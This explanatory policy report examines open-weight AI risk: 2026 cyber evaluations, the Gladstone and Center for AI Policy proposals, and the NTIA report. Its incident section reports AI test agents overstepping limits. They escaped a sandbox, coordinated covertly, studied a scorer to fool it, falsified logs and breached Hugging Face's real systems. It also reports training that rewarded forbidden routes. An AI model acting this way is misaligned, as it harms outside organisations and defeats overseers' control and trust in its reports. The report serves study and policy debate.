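The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking full control. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's gpt-oss study used smaller simulated networks, and no model solved any of them without hints. The two exercises differ, so they don't give an exact rate of progress, but models have clearly improved.

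AISI's simulated network had no active defences and no staff watching for intruders. A model that succeeds there could attack a small, poorly defended organisation, but a bank's security team might notice and stop it. Repeated failure is also riskier outside a simulation. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably give the intruder away.

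Anthropic's June 2026 card describes Mythos 5 as its most capable model on cyber tasks, though only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Both are closed models. If a model with the same skill could be downloaded, defenders would have to rely on fixing vulnerabilities before attackers found them.

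## The 2026 incidents and the risk of losing control

AISI uses its simulated network to measure what a model can do when researchers tell it to attack. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for publishing open-weight models. Nobody had told them to attack the company. By early August, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed incidents of their own. NTIA had called loss of control speculative in 2024, and people who disagreed about the risk could now argue about real events.

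### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

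Many of the tasks were impossible because the test's developers had unintentionally included flaws that nobody can exploit in the intended way. Every model OpenAI has tried has failed at the same 198 of the 898 tasks. An agent with one of these tasks could work for days without making progress, and OpenAI had given some agents enough computing time to do that.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study what the agents did next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that on 8 July, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved set. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned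 work to hundreds of others.

Agents got past the controls on internet access, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The main attack began the next day and involved about 700 agents. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

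About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, but without the filters that customers' requests pass through.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the paper describing the test that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully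 by submitting the calculated flags, without carrying out the attack.

OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. The evidence is consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer in their reasoning, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the investigators had an AI system pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

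Studying an evaluator in order to deceive it is closer to what people fear in a loss of control than copying answers, which is ordinary cheating. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The investigators found that this behavior was aimed at the automatic scorer, and saw only rare, weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

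Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it counted as social engineering (tricking a person into helping). No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

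Limits on the investigation make these details less reliable. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better behaved or better coordinated than they were. The broad course of the attack is more certain because Hugging Face and OpenAI each reconstructed it from their own records.

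### Discovery and shutdown

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. During training in May, agents had exchanged messages through the same service and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. In early July agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. It replaced the service and let the tests resume on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

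Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the activity had already died down. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why they stopped. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have stopped them in response.

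Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were taking over part of its own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used access material that the earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

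OpenAI stopped the tests that day, deleted the accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Staff later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI therefore needed more than a week to find every copy, even though all of them were on its own machines.

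### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the tests were meant to take place in isolated, fictional environments, but a configuration error gave the models access to real ones.

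The open connection was therefore a human mistake, and a model that attacks a target it has been told is fictional is doing the task it was given. The models' behavior once there were signs that the targets were real is more revealing. Paganini reports that it differed among the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype).

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what a criminal could do with the agents, so a configuration error does not explain what happened in its tests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents working on two of its hacking challenges targeted real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The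 attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had also not explicitly told them what they must not do online, and that the institute thinks this is one of five factors that may have contributed. OpenAI's agents had a much clearer instruction about how to complete their task, but they spent days trying to get around it.

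### Early warnings or security failures

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly acted outside human direction, but the evidence on whether people could readily stop them is mixed. OpenAI's repair in early July did not prevent the attack, but both companies cut the agents off once they understood what was happening. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Nobody died, and none of these events came near the catastrophic scenario, in which people cannot stop a system at all or can stop it only after mass harm.

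One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls the attack "a major warning shot". The best support for this view comes from OpenAI's review of how it had trained the research model. In some training tasks, the model had received a reward after getting an answer by a forbidden route, which made it more likely to try such routes again. Both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. Replacing the compromised service in July did not remove this tendency, because it was in the model's weights. If developers keep rewarding persistence and using training tasks that contain mistakes, more capable models could learn the same habits and do more damage.

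The breach can be seen as an ordinary security failure, partly because OpenAI missed warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI might have prevented the breach if it had stopped the run on 27 June or kept its test machines properly separate. The agents also showed no sign of pursuing wider goals. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". When the remaining agents lost their access on 13 July, some noted that their credentials had expired and decided to wait.

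OpenAI adds that its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. In its later experiments, the model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from the company that had the incident, and no one outside it has confirmed them.

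The security explanation accounts well for how the agents got out and why the attack lasted so long, but not for why hundreds of them attacked a company unrelated to their task, often after noting that this was out of bounds. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, and it also suggests that good security can contain this kind of behaviour for now, if whoever runs the model has it.

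### Stopping a published model

That condition is hard to meet for models with open weights. Someone who downloads a model can run it without protections like those in OpenAI's commercial products, as OpenAI did in its test, and may have no security team to notice what the model does.

Shutdown would also work differently for a published model. OpenAI could stop its research model everywhere because it controlled every copy, and on 25 July it also halted the models derived from it. The developer of a published model could warn users, release a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one. Cloud companies could close the accounts of customers who ran it dangerously. Each user could switch off their own copy, but nobody could make all users do so or list every copy and modified version. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026),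 a House bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. A company could not shut down copies of a published model that other people hold.

OpenAI learned how often the research model had cheated in training when it reviewed its records after the attack. If a developer made the same discovery after publishing a model's weights, it would be too late to withhold them. Investigators would also have less evidence, because the transcripts that explained the agents' behaviour came from OpenAI's own logs, and a private user might keep no logs or refuse to share them.

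But all the models in these incidents ran on systems that their developers or AISI controlled, and none of those named was open-weight. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented any of the three. The incidents are better evidence for stricter rules on testing inside AI companies than for limits on publication.

Hardware is another obstacle. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3, the model from the compute example, takes up 671 gigabytes, which would fill 21 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. A person can rent suitable machines instead, but the cloud company can cut him off. The July attack also depended on the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, some of which ran for days, and few private owners could pay for computing on that scale. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve and memory gets cheaper, and it never applied to governments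 or large criminal groups.

Hugging Face also did not need the developer's help to end the attack on its own systems. It revoked credentials and closed the flaws that the agents had used. These steps would have worked just as well against a downloaded model. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready, but said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

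### Self-replication

A model would be much harder to shut down if it could copy itself to new machines faster than people could find them. AISI tests models for the skills this would take, such as obtaining computing power and getting a copy of the model running on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success rates on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

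The tests take place in controlled, simplified settings, and AISI cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. In a real attempt, a model would have to pay for large machines, keep the copy running for weeks and avoid detection by cloud companies that watch for fraud. A model with a high average score can also fail one step nearly every time, which is enough to stop the whole process.

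The July attack does not fill this gap. The agents gained control of outside machines and used them for days, which is part of what self-replication would require. But OpenAI's account of what was taken lists credentials, data and code, and does not mention the agents' own weights.

Publishing a model's weights would make it much easier for an agent running on that model to obtain a copy of them. A closed model has to get its weights out of its developer's storage, which companies can guard closely, before it can run anywhere else. An agent running on a published model could download the weights from a public website like any other user. It would still need somewhere to run them, so the companies that rent out large machines would be the best remaining place to stop it.

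## The Gladstone action plan of 2024 and its proposal to outlaw publishing weights

In February 2024, Gladstone AI, a consultancy working for the US State Department, recommended that the government consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful AI models. The recommendation was part of an action plan that Gladstone published on 11 March.

### A report for a nonproliferation office

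Gladstone was a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI. Three of the four wrote the plan: the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at the brothers' early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that other departments were responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which also deals with nuclear, chemical and biological risks. The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

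The work took thirteen months. In the published summary of *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say that they consulted more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI developers. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the views are their own and not those of the State Department or the US government. Press reports accurately called the plan "government-commissioned", since the government paid for it, but this does not mean that the government agreed with it.

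### Why the plan targets the spread of AI

The plan addresses two risks, weaponization and loss of control, and its central claim is that proliferation increases both. Each additional group with access to a dangerous model could use it in an attack, and each additional developer training advanced systems could lose control of one. If this is right, a government can reduce both risks by slowing the spread of AI, without first deciding which is more likely. The plan therefore covers everything a new developer would need, including chips, research results and finished weights.

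Harris and his co-authors also argue that competition pushes the leading companies to compromise on safety and security, even though the companies know about the dangers. Poor security could let a foreign state steal a model's weights and use the model against the United States. Harris and his co-authors conclude that voluntary restraint isn't enough and the government has to intervene.

The claim about proliferation is stronger for weapons than for loss of control. According to TIME, the full report says that advanced systems built with current techniques may be uncontrollable. If so, a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, and limiting access would only reduce the number of chances for one to happen.

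Harris and colleagues concede that the size and timing of the risks are highly uncertain, that some of their recommendations may be flawed, and that excessive regulation could harm innovation. They still argue that risks this severe and irreversible call for a wide margin of safety. "Defense in depth" means using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is disastrous.

### Five lines of effort and a licensing agency

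The plan groups its proposals into five "lines of effort":

- In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and control the supply chain, including exports.
- The government would train officials, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
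- It would fund research on safety and security, and develop standards.
- Congress would create a permanent regulator and a system of legal liability, for the period from the fourth year onwards.
- Diplomats would seek to put the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to verify compliance and an agreement among allies to control the supply chain.

The new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), would write rules and issue licences. According to TIME, the full report proposes that FAISA use two compute thresholds. Developers would need permission to train and deploy a model above the lower threshold, and training a model above the higher one would be illegal. FAISA could raise the higher threshold as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

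The government would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. The full report suggests granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that could reveal their use in a large training run.

### Breakout time

The plan compares how strict different rules would be using "breakout time," the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best one available. Arms-control specialists use the same term for the time a state would need to make enough nuclear material for a bomb. In both cases, a longer breakout time gives governments more time to notice a project and respond before it succeeds.

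The plan gives the example of rules that would make an actor need 18 months, on worst-case assumptions, to train an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Regulators would choose their own target based on how much warning their contingency planners needed.

A simplified calculation shows what such a target implies:

breakout time = training compute ÷ computing speed the actor can sustain

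Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds:

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of early 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a real training run, so an unlicensed group would need about 1,100 of them to finish in 18 months. To keep the breakout time that long, the government would have to stop any such group from using more. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

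If a new training technique halved the compute required, the same 1,100 chips would finish in nine months, and the government would have to halve the limit to restore the original margin. The full report therefore suggests that the regulator could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it concedes that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

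Publishing a model's weights defeats this approach, because someone who downloads an equivalent of GPT-4 doesn't need to train one. Breakout time for that level of ability falls from 18 months to the time the download takes. A regulator that relied on this measure would find it very hard to allow the release of any model near the frontier. Stealing the weights would shorten the thief's breakout time in the same way, which is one reason the plan puts so much emphasis on security at AI companies.

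### The proposal on weights

The public summary does not call for a ban on publishing weights. It lists open-access models among the reasons that advanced AI is prone to spread, and recommends that Congress create a "criminal and civil liability regime". This could define who is responsible for damage caused by AI and how much blame each company in the supply chain bears.

According to TIME, the full report recommends that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences, and says that violators could face jail. TIME does not mention a compute threshold for the offence or a length of sentence.

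An example in the full report suggests which models might be affected. It divides models into four tiers, with boundaries at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could also put a model in the third tier. The report describes a leak of weights from that tier as irreversible and possibly a significant risk to national security, so a developer could hardly have published them. It describes models in the fourth tier as too dangerous to develop for now.

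By the earlier estimates, DeepSeek-V3 would fall in the third tier and Llama 3.1 405B in the fourth. Their developers published both models later in 2024. GPT-4, which was already on sale, would also fall in the fourth tier. That placement does not quite fit TIME's description, in which the limit on training might be just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Edouard Harris later responded to readers who had taken these numbers as proposals. He said the numbers were only examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any specific figure would soon be out of date. Not fixing the thresholds is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it leaves unclear which models the ban on publication would cover, and therefore how much research and business it would stop.

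The full report also proposes making developers liable for harm under a duty of care that includes protecting their weights. Developers of less powerful models could choose the stricter licensing rules in return for protection from strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. A developer who published weights without that protection might have to pay for harm that strangers caused with them. This risk could stop a small company or a university from publishing weights even without a criminal ban.

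Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to the ban. The low cost of stripping the safeguards from published weights persuaded them, and Harris added that nobody can withdraw a published model that later proves dangerous.

### Reception

The State Department did not respond to TIME's requests for comment on the plan, or say whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors.

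The best-known reaction came from Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Responding to a summary of the proposed ban on training above a compute threshold, he called it "extremely unlikely to be adopted by the United States government". Some outlets have wrongly applied this remark to the ban on publishing weights. Allen pointed out that US policy used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other duties, not to make training illegal, and he did not expect this to change without an outside shock.

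Allen's comment on open weights was more sympathetic. He agreed that open-source AI makes the risks harder for policymakers to manage, but asked whether a ban would move the open-source community to Europe. This is a serious problem for any national ban. An American law could stop Meta from publishing a model in the United States, but not DeepSeek from publishing one in China, and Americans could still download it unless the law also covered possession or use. The plan proposes to extend the rules abroad by treaty, but that would take years, and China would need a reason to join.

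Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the fear that AI could cause human extinction, agreed with most of the plan's description of the danger but thought it would not convince sceptics. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, but the report relied on a few alarming anecdotes and did not say how many interviewees shared the concerns, so a reader could suspect that the anecdotes came from the most worried people. Some insiders at AI companies had put the chance of AI causing a disaster with global and irreversible effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. No such disaster occurred. That does not refute the estimates, but their range was too wide and the event too vaguely defined to support a criminal law.

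Mowshowitz also thought that the report left out the best arguments against regulation, including governments' poor record of regulating well and the risk that large companies would bend the rules in their favour. He supported tiered licensing in principle but considered the example thresholds far too low. He would have started the duty to protect weights at 10^25 FLOP at the lowest, and more realistically at 10^26. He would not have banned training outright below 10^27.

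Higher thresholds would make the rules easier to accept but leave more published models outside them. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could publish both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B without a licence. The right threshold depends on what models of a given size can do, which the plan's interviews could not establish. Trials and tests like those of 2025 and 2026, after the plan was published, are better evidence.

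### The Center for AI Policy's model law

Gladstone's plan did not include draft legislation, but the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, posted a model law on the day the plan was released. The group's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) is a complete text that members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. The group said that the act corresponded to the plan's fourth line of effort, although it did not necessarily agree with all of Gladstone's suggestions. The act's proposed regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, had almost the same name as the one in Gladstone's plan.

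Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section in April 2024. It also has four tiers, but relies less on compute than Gladstone's example does:

| Tier | Example in Gladstone's full report | Center for AI Policy's model law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | Below 10^24 FLOP at first: no restrictions |
| 2 | From 10^23 FLOP | From 10^24 FLOP at first: registration before training, monthly tests |
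| 3 | From 10^24 FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | Abilities that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier: permits |
| 4 | From 10^25 FLOP: too dangerous to develop for now | Regulator to define within 12 months |

The developer of a third-tier model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. Panels of three officials would decide on applications, normally within 60 days. For a weights permit, they would consider how dangerous the weights were and whether the developer knew its customers' identities, could prevent theft and would restrict access to permit holders.

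The bill does not explicitly outlaw open weights. It requires the regulator to weigh the difficulty of withdrawing an open model against the benefits of open development, and forbids automatic decisions. But the criteria for deployment include plans to trace the model's use, limit the risks from fine-tuning, and monitor the model and shut it down if necessary. Mowshowitz concluded that an open-weight model would fail five of the eight criteria he counted. He supported most of the bill and thought this was the correct outcome for a truly dangerous model. In practice, a developer could apply to publish such a model but would have very little chance of approval.

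The criminal provisions are much more specific than TIME's account of the Gladstone plan. A person would commit a felony, with a prison sentence of 10 to 25 years, by doing any of the following:

- ignoring an emergency order;
- training a model after the regulator had refused a permit;
- knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit;
- knowingly making false statements in an application, or fraudulently promising safety precautions.

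Lesser offences, including using or improving a frontier model without a permit, would carry six months to a year. Publishing weights is not a separate felony on this list. However, a developer that knowingly published weights its permit required it to keep private would be breaking a condition of the permit and could face at least ten years.

Mowshowitz noticed that someone who never applied for a permit might face only the lesser charge, while someone who applied, was refused and went ahead anyway would commit a felony. So a developer who expected a refusal would have a reason not to apply.

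In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, impose a general moratorium or seize model weights. Seizure would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would be stopping speech before publication. American courts have treated computer source code as speech. If they took the same view of weights, Duffield's objection would be strongest against the weights permit. But weights, unlike source code, are numbers that nobody can read for their meaning.

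Neil Chilson argued in the magazine *Reason* that the bill would cover harmless systems such as weather models and force open-source projects to track their users. Green-Lowe (2024), replying as director of the Center for AI Policy in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, said that the bill exempted weather models, spared open-source projects the application fees and required regulators to treat those projects fairly. This only partly answers Chilson's point about tracking. Most open-source projects would fall below the third tier and escape the requirement, but the developer of a third-tier model would have to apply under criteria that include knowing its customers and tracing the model's use, which is impossible for someone who posts weights for anonymous download.

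### What became of the proposals

The State Department did not publicly take up Gladstone's plan. By the time the plan was released, Beall had left the company to start a super PAC, a group that raises money to influence elections. Its aim was to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed no such law that year. In June, Gladstone AI (2024) announced a shorter guide for Congress, in which it called for licensing, liability and whistleblower protections. The announcement did not mention a ban on publishing weights.

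The model law did no better. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post from the week the bill was launched, quotes a Politico Pro report that it had no sponsors in Congress. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page lists a successor from April 2025, the Responsible AI Act, which the group presented mainly as testing requirements for advanced systems.

In July 2024, about five months after Gladstone delivered its plan, NTIA reached the opposite conclusion on open weights, advising the government to monitor rather than restrict them. A 2026 bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence again proposed prison terms.

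## The NTIA report of 2024: monitoring instead of restriction

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the inquiry that led NTIA to advise leaving open weights unrestricted. Congress had taken up the subject a few months earlier, after a leak at Meta.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers it approved. Within days someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could take it down.

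Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. In a letter of 6 June 2023, they told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should have expected its LLaMA model to spread. As an example of the model's weak safeguards, they said that LLaMA wrote a note from a pretend son who needed money, while ChatGPT refused. The senators worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. They also accepted that open models let outsiders find and fix weaknesses and help keep a few companies from dominating AI.

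In the letter, the senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access there, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish. They did not call for a ban, but experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* still saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, while Meta reaffirmed its "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for general download, under a licence that restricted only the very largest companies and a few uses.

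Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the public and the Secretary of State and report to the president on the risks and benefits of widely available model weights. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, the month Gladstone delivered its plan, and received 332.

### How to work out marginal risk

Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge open models by their marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had just set out a method for doing so. Kapoor is one of the two Princeton researchers who later described AI as a normal technology. The paper's 25 authors also included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

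Take a person with no training who wants to make a known virus and downloads a model that can restate published biology. The analysis starts with four steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is, what resources he has and how he would use the model.
2. Describe the existing risk. Without the model, he could find the same facts on Wikipedia or in journals.
3. Describe the existing defences. He would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the law forbids what he is doing.
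4. Work out what the release adds. Here it adds little, because the model only repeats what he could have read.

Kapoor and colleagues then ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk, and require analysts to state their assumptions and uncertainties.

In the fourth step, a closed model's refusals matter only if the open model offers help that a person could not easily get elsewhere. The release can seem to add something when the comparison is a closed model with working safeguards, because the closed model would refuse a question that the open one would answer. But if the person can read the same information on Wikipedia, the refusal barely changes his chance of success.

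Suppose that a more capable model can also diagnose failed experiments. Of 1,000 people who try to make the virus with a search engine, 10 succeed, and with the new model 15 would. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the comparison:

| What people could use instead | Successes per 1,000 | Added by publishing the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10 | 5 |
| An equally capable closed model with safeguards that usually work | 11 | 4 |
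| The same closed model with safeguards that fail | 15 | 0 |
| A weaker open-weight model that is already public | 13 | 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can get around their safeguards too. The better those safeguards work, the more risk it adds to release a model's weights.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA counts a risk only if it exceeds both the risk from closed models and the risk from search engines, other technology and smaller AI models. When the policy under discussion would restrict weights, the risk must also exceed that from weights already in circulation. In the invented example with working safeguards, NTIA would therefore count only the last 2 successes. The agency added that this way of counting did not make it wise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe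 ones existed.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

Their own analysis of two kinds of misuse gave opposite results. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use AI for the same purpose, and the operator of a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a security tester's. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict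 particular people and many of those models could run on a phone or laptop.

Kapoor and colleagues gave hacking a low rating on the stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The hacking results of 2026 make that assumption less safe. The researchers also left out scenarios in which AI takes control, which they called speculative, and acknowledged that their method could not capture risks nobody had thought of. The method also cannot weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so it cannot by itself settle whether to publish a model.

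Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that governments and companies should prepare to keep some models closed. They accepted that publication had done more good than harm for most software and AI so far, and thought that existing models were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

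Much of their case is that openness helps defenders less, and attackers more, with AI models than with ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, programmers can usually fix it and users can install the fix. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and an attacker has an incentive to keep the faulty version.

Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get some of the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, or give approved researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get. The developer would still decide who may study the model, which open weights avoid. The LLaMA leak also showed that a model shared only with approved researchers can easily become public.

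Any restriction would also become less effective over time. According to Seger and colleagues, training GPT-3, the most powerful language model of 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, but by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equivalent for $450,000. If costs keep falling at that rate, many groups will be able to afford to train a model in a few years that only a few companies can afford today. Seger and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they thought a withheld model might become safe to publish once society had better defences, but a delay helps only if someone builds those defences in the meantime.

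Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor Seger and colleagues claimed that the open language models of 2023 could cause a catastrophe, and both groups wanted better risk assessments. They disagreed about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues wanted proof of significant marginal risk before new restrictions, because rules that hold developers responsible for later uses of a model may be impossible for open developers to meet. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, because a release is permanent.

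Later events lend some support to Seger and colleagues, who cited a 2023 warning from Anthropic that AI could significantly help with biological misuse within two to three years. Leading developers adopted stricter precautions in 2025, which fits that forecast but does not prove that a model has helped anyone make a weapon. If governments had required such proof before acting, they would still not have acted, even as open models caught up.

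### What NTIA found

NTIA published its report in July 2024. It found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than public information on the internet. It thought this could change with models trained on confidential or specially selected data, or with models much better at multi-step reasoning. It also pointed out that information might not be the main obstacle to making weapons.

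The agency was less sure about cyberattacks. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people into handing over information. Experienced hackers already had good free tools and might see little reason to switch.

NTIA considered whether to restrict weights, monitor the risks, or accept and promote openness, and it chose monitoring. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

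Several of the report's objections would apply to almost any restriction. Limits on publication would slow research, including research on safety. Like the Gladstone plan, they could push investment and talent abroad, and they would not bind other countries. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A rule aimed at large models would miss existing harms, because people were making abusive sexual images with models far below the size threshold in the executive order.

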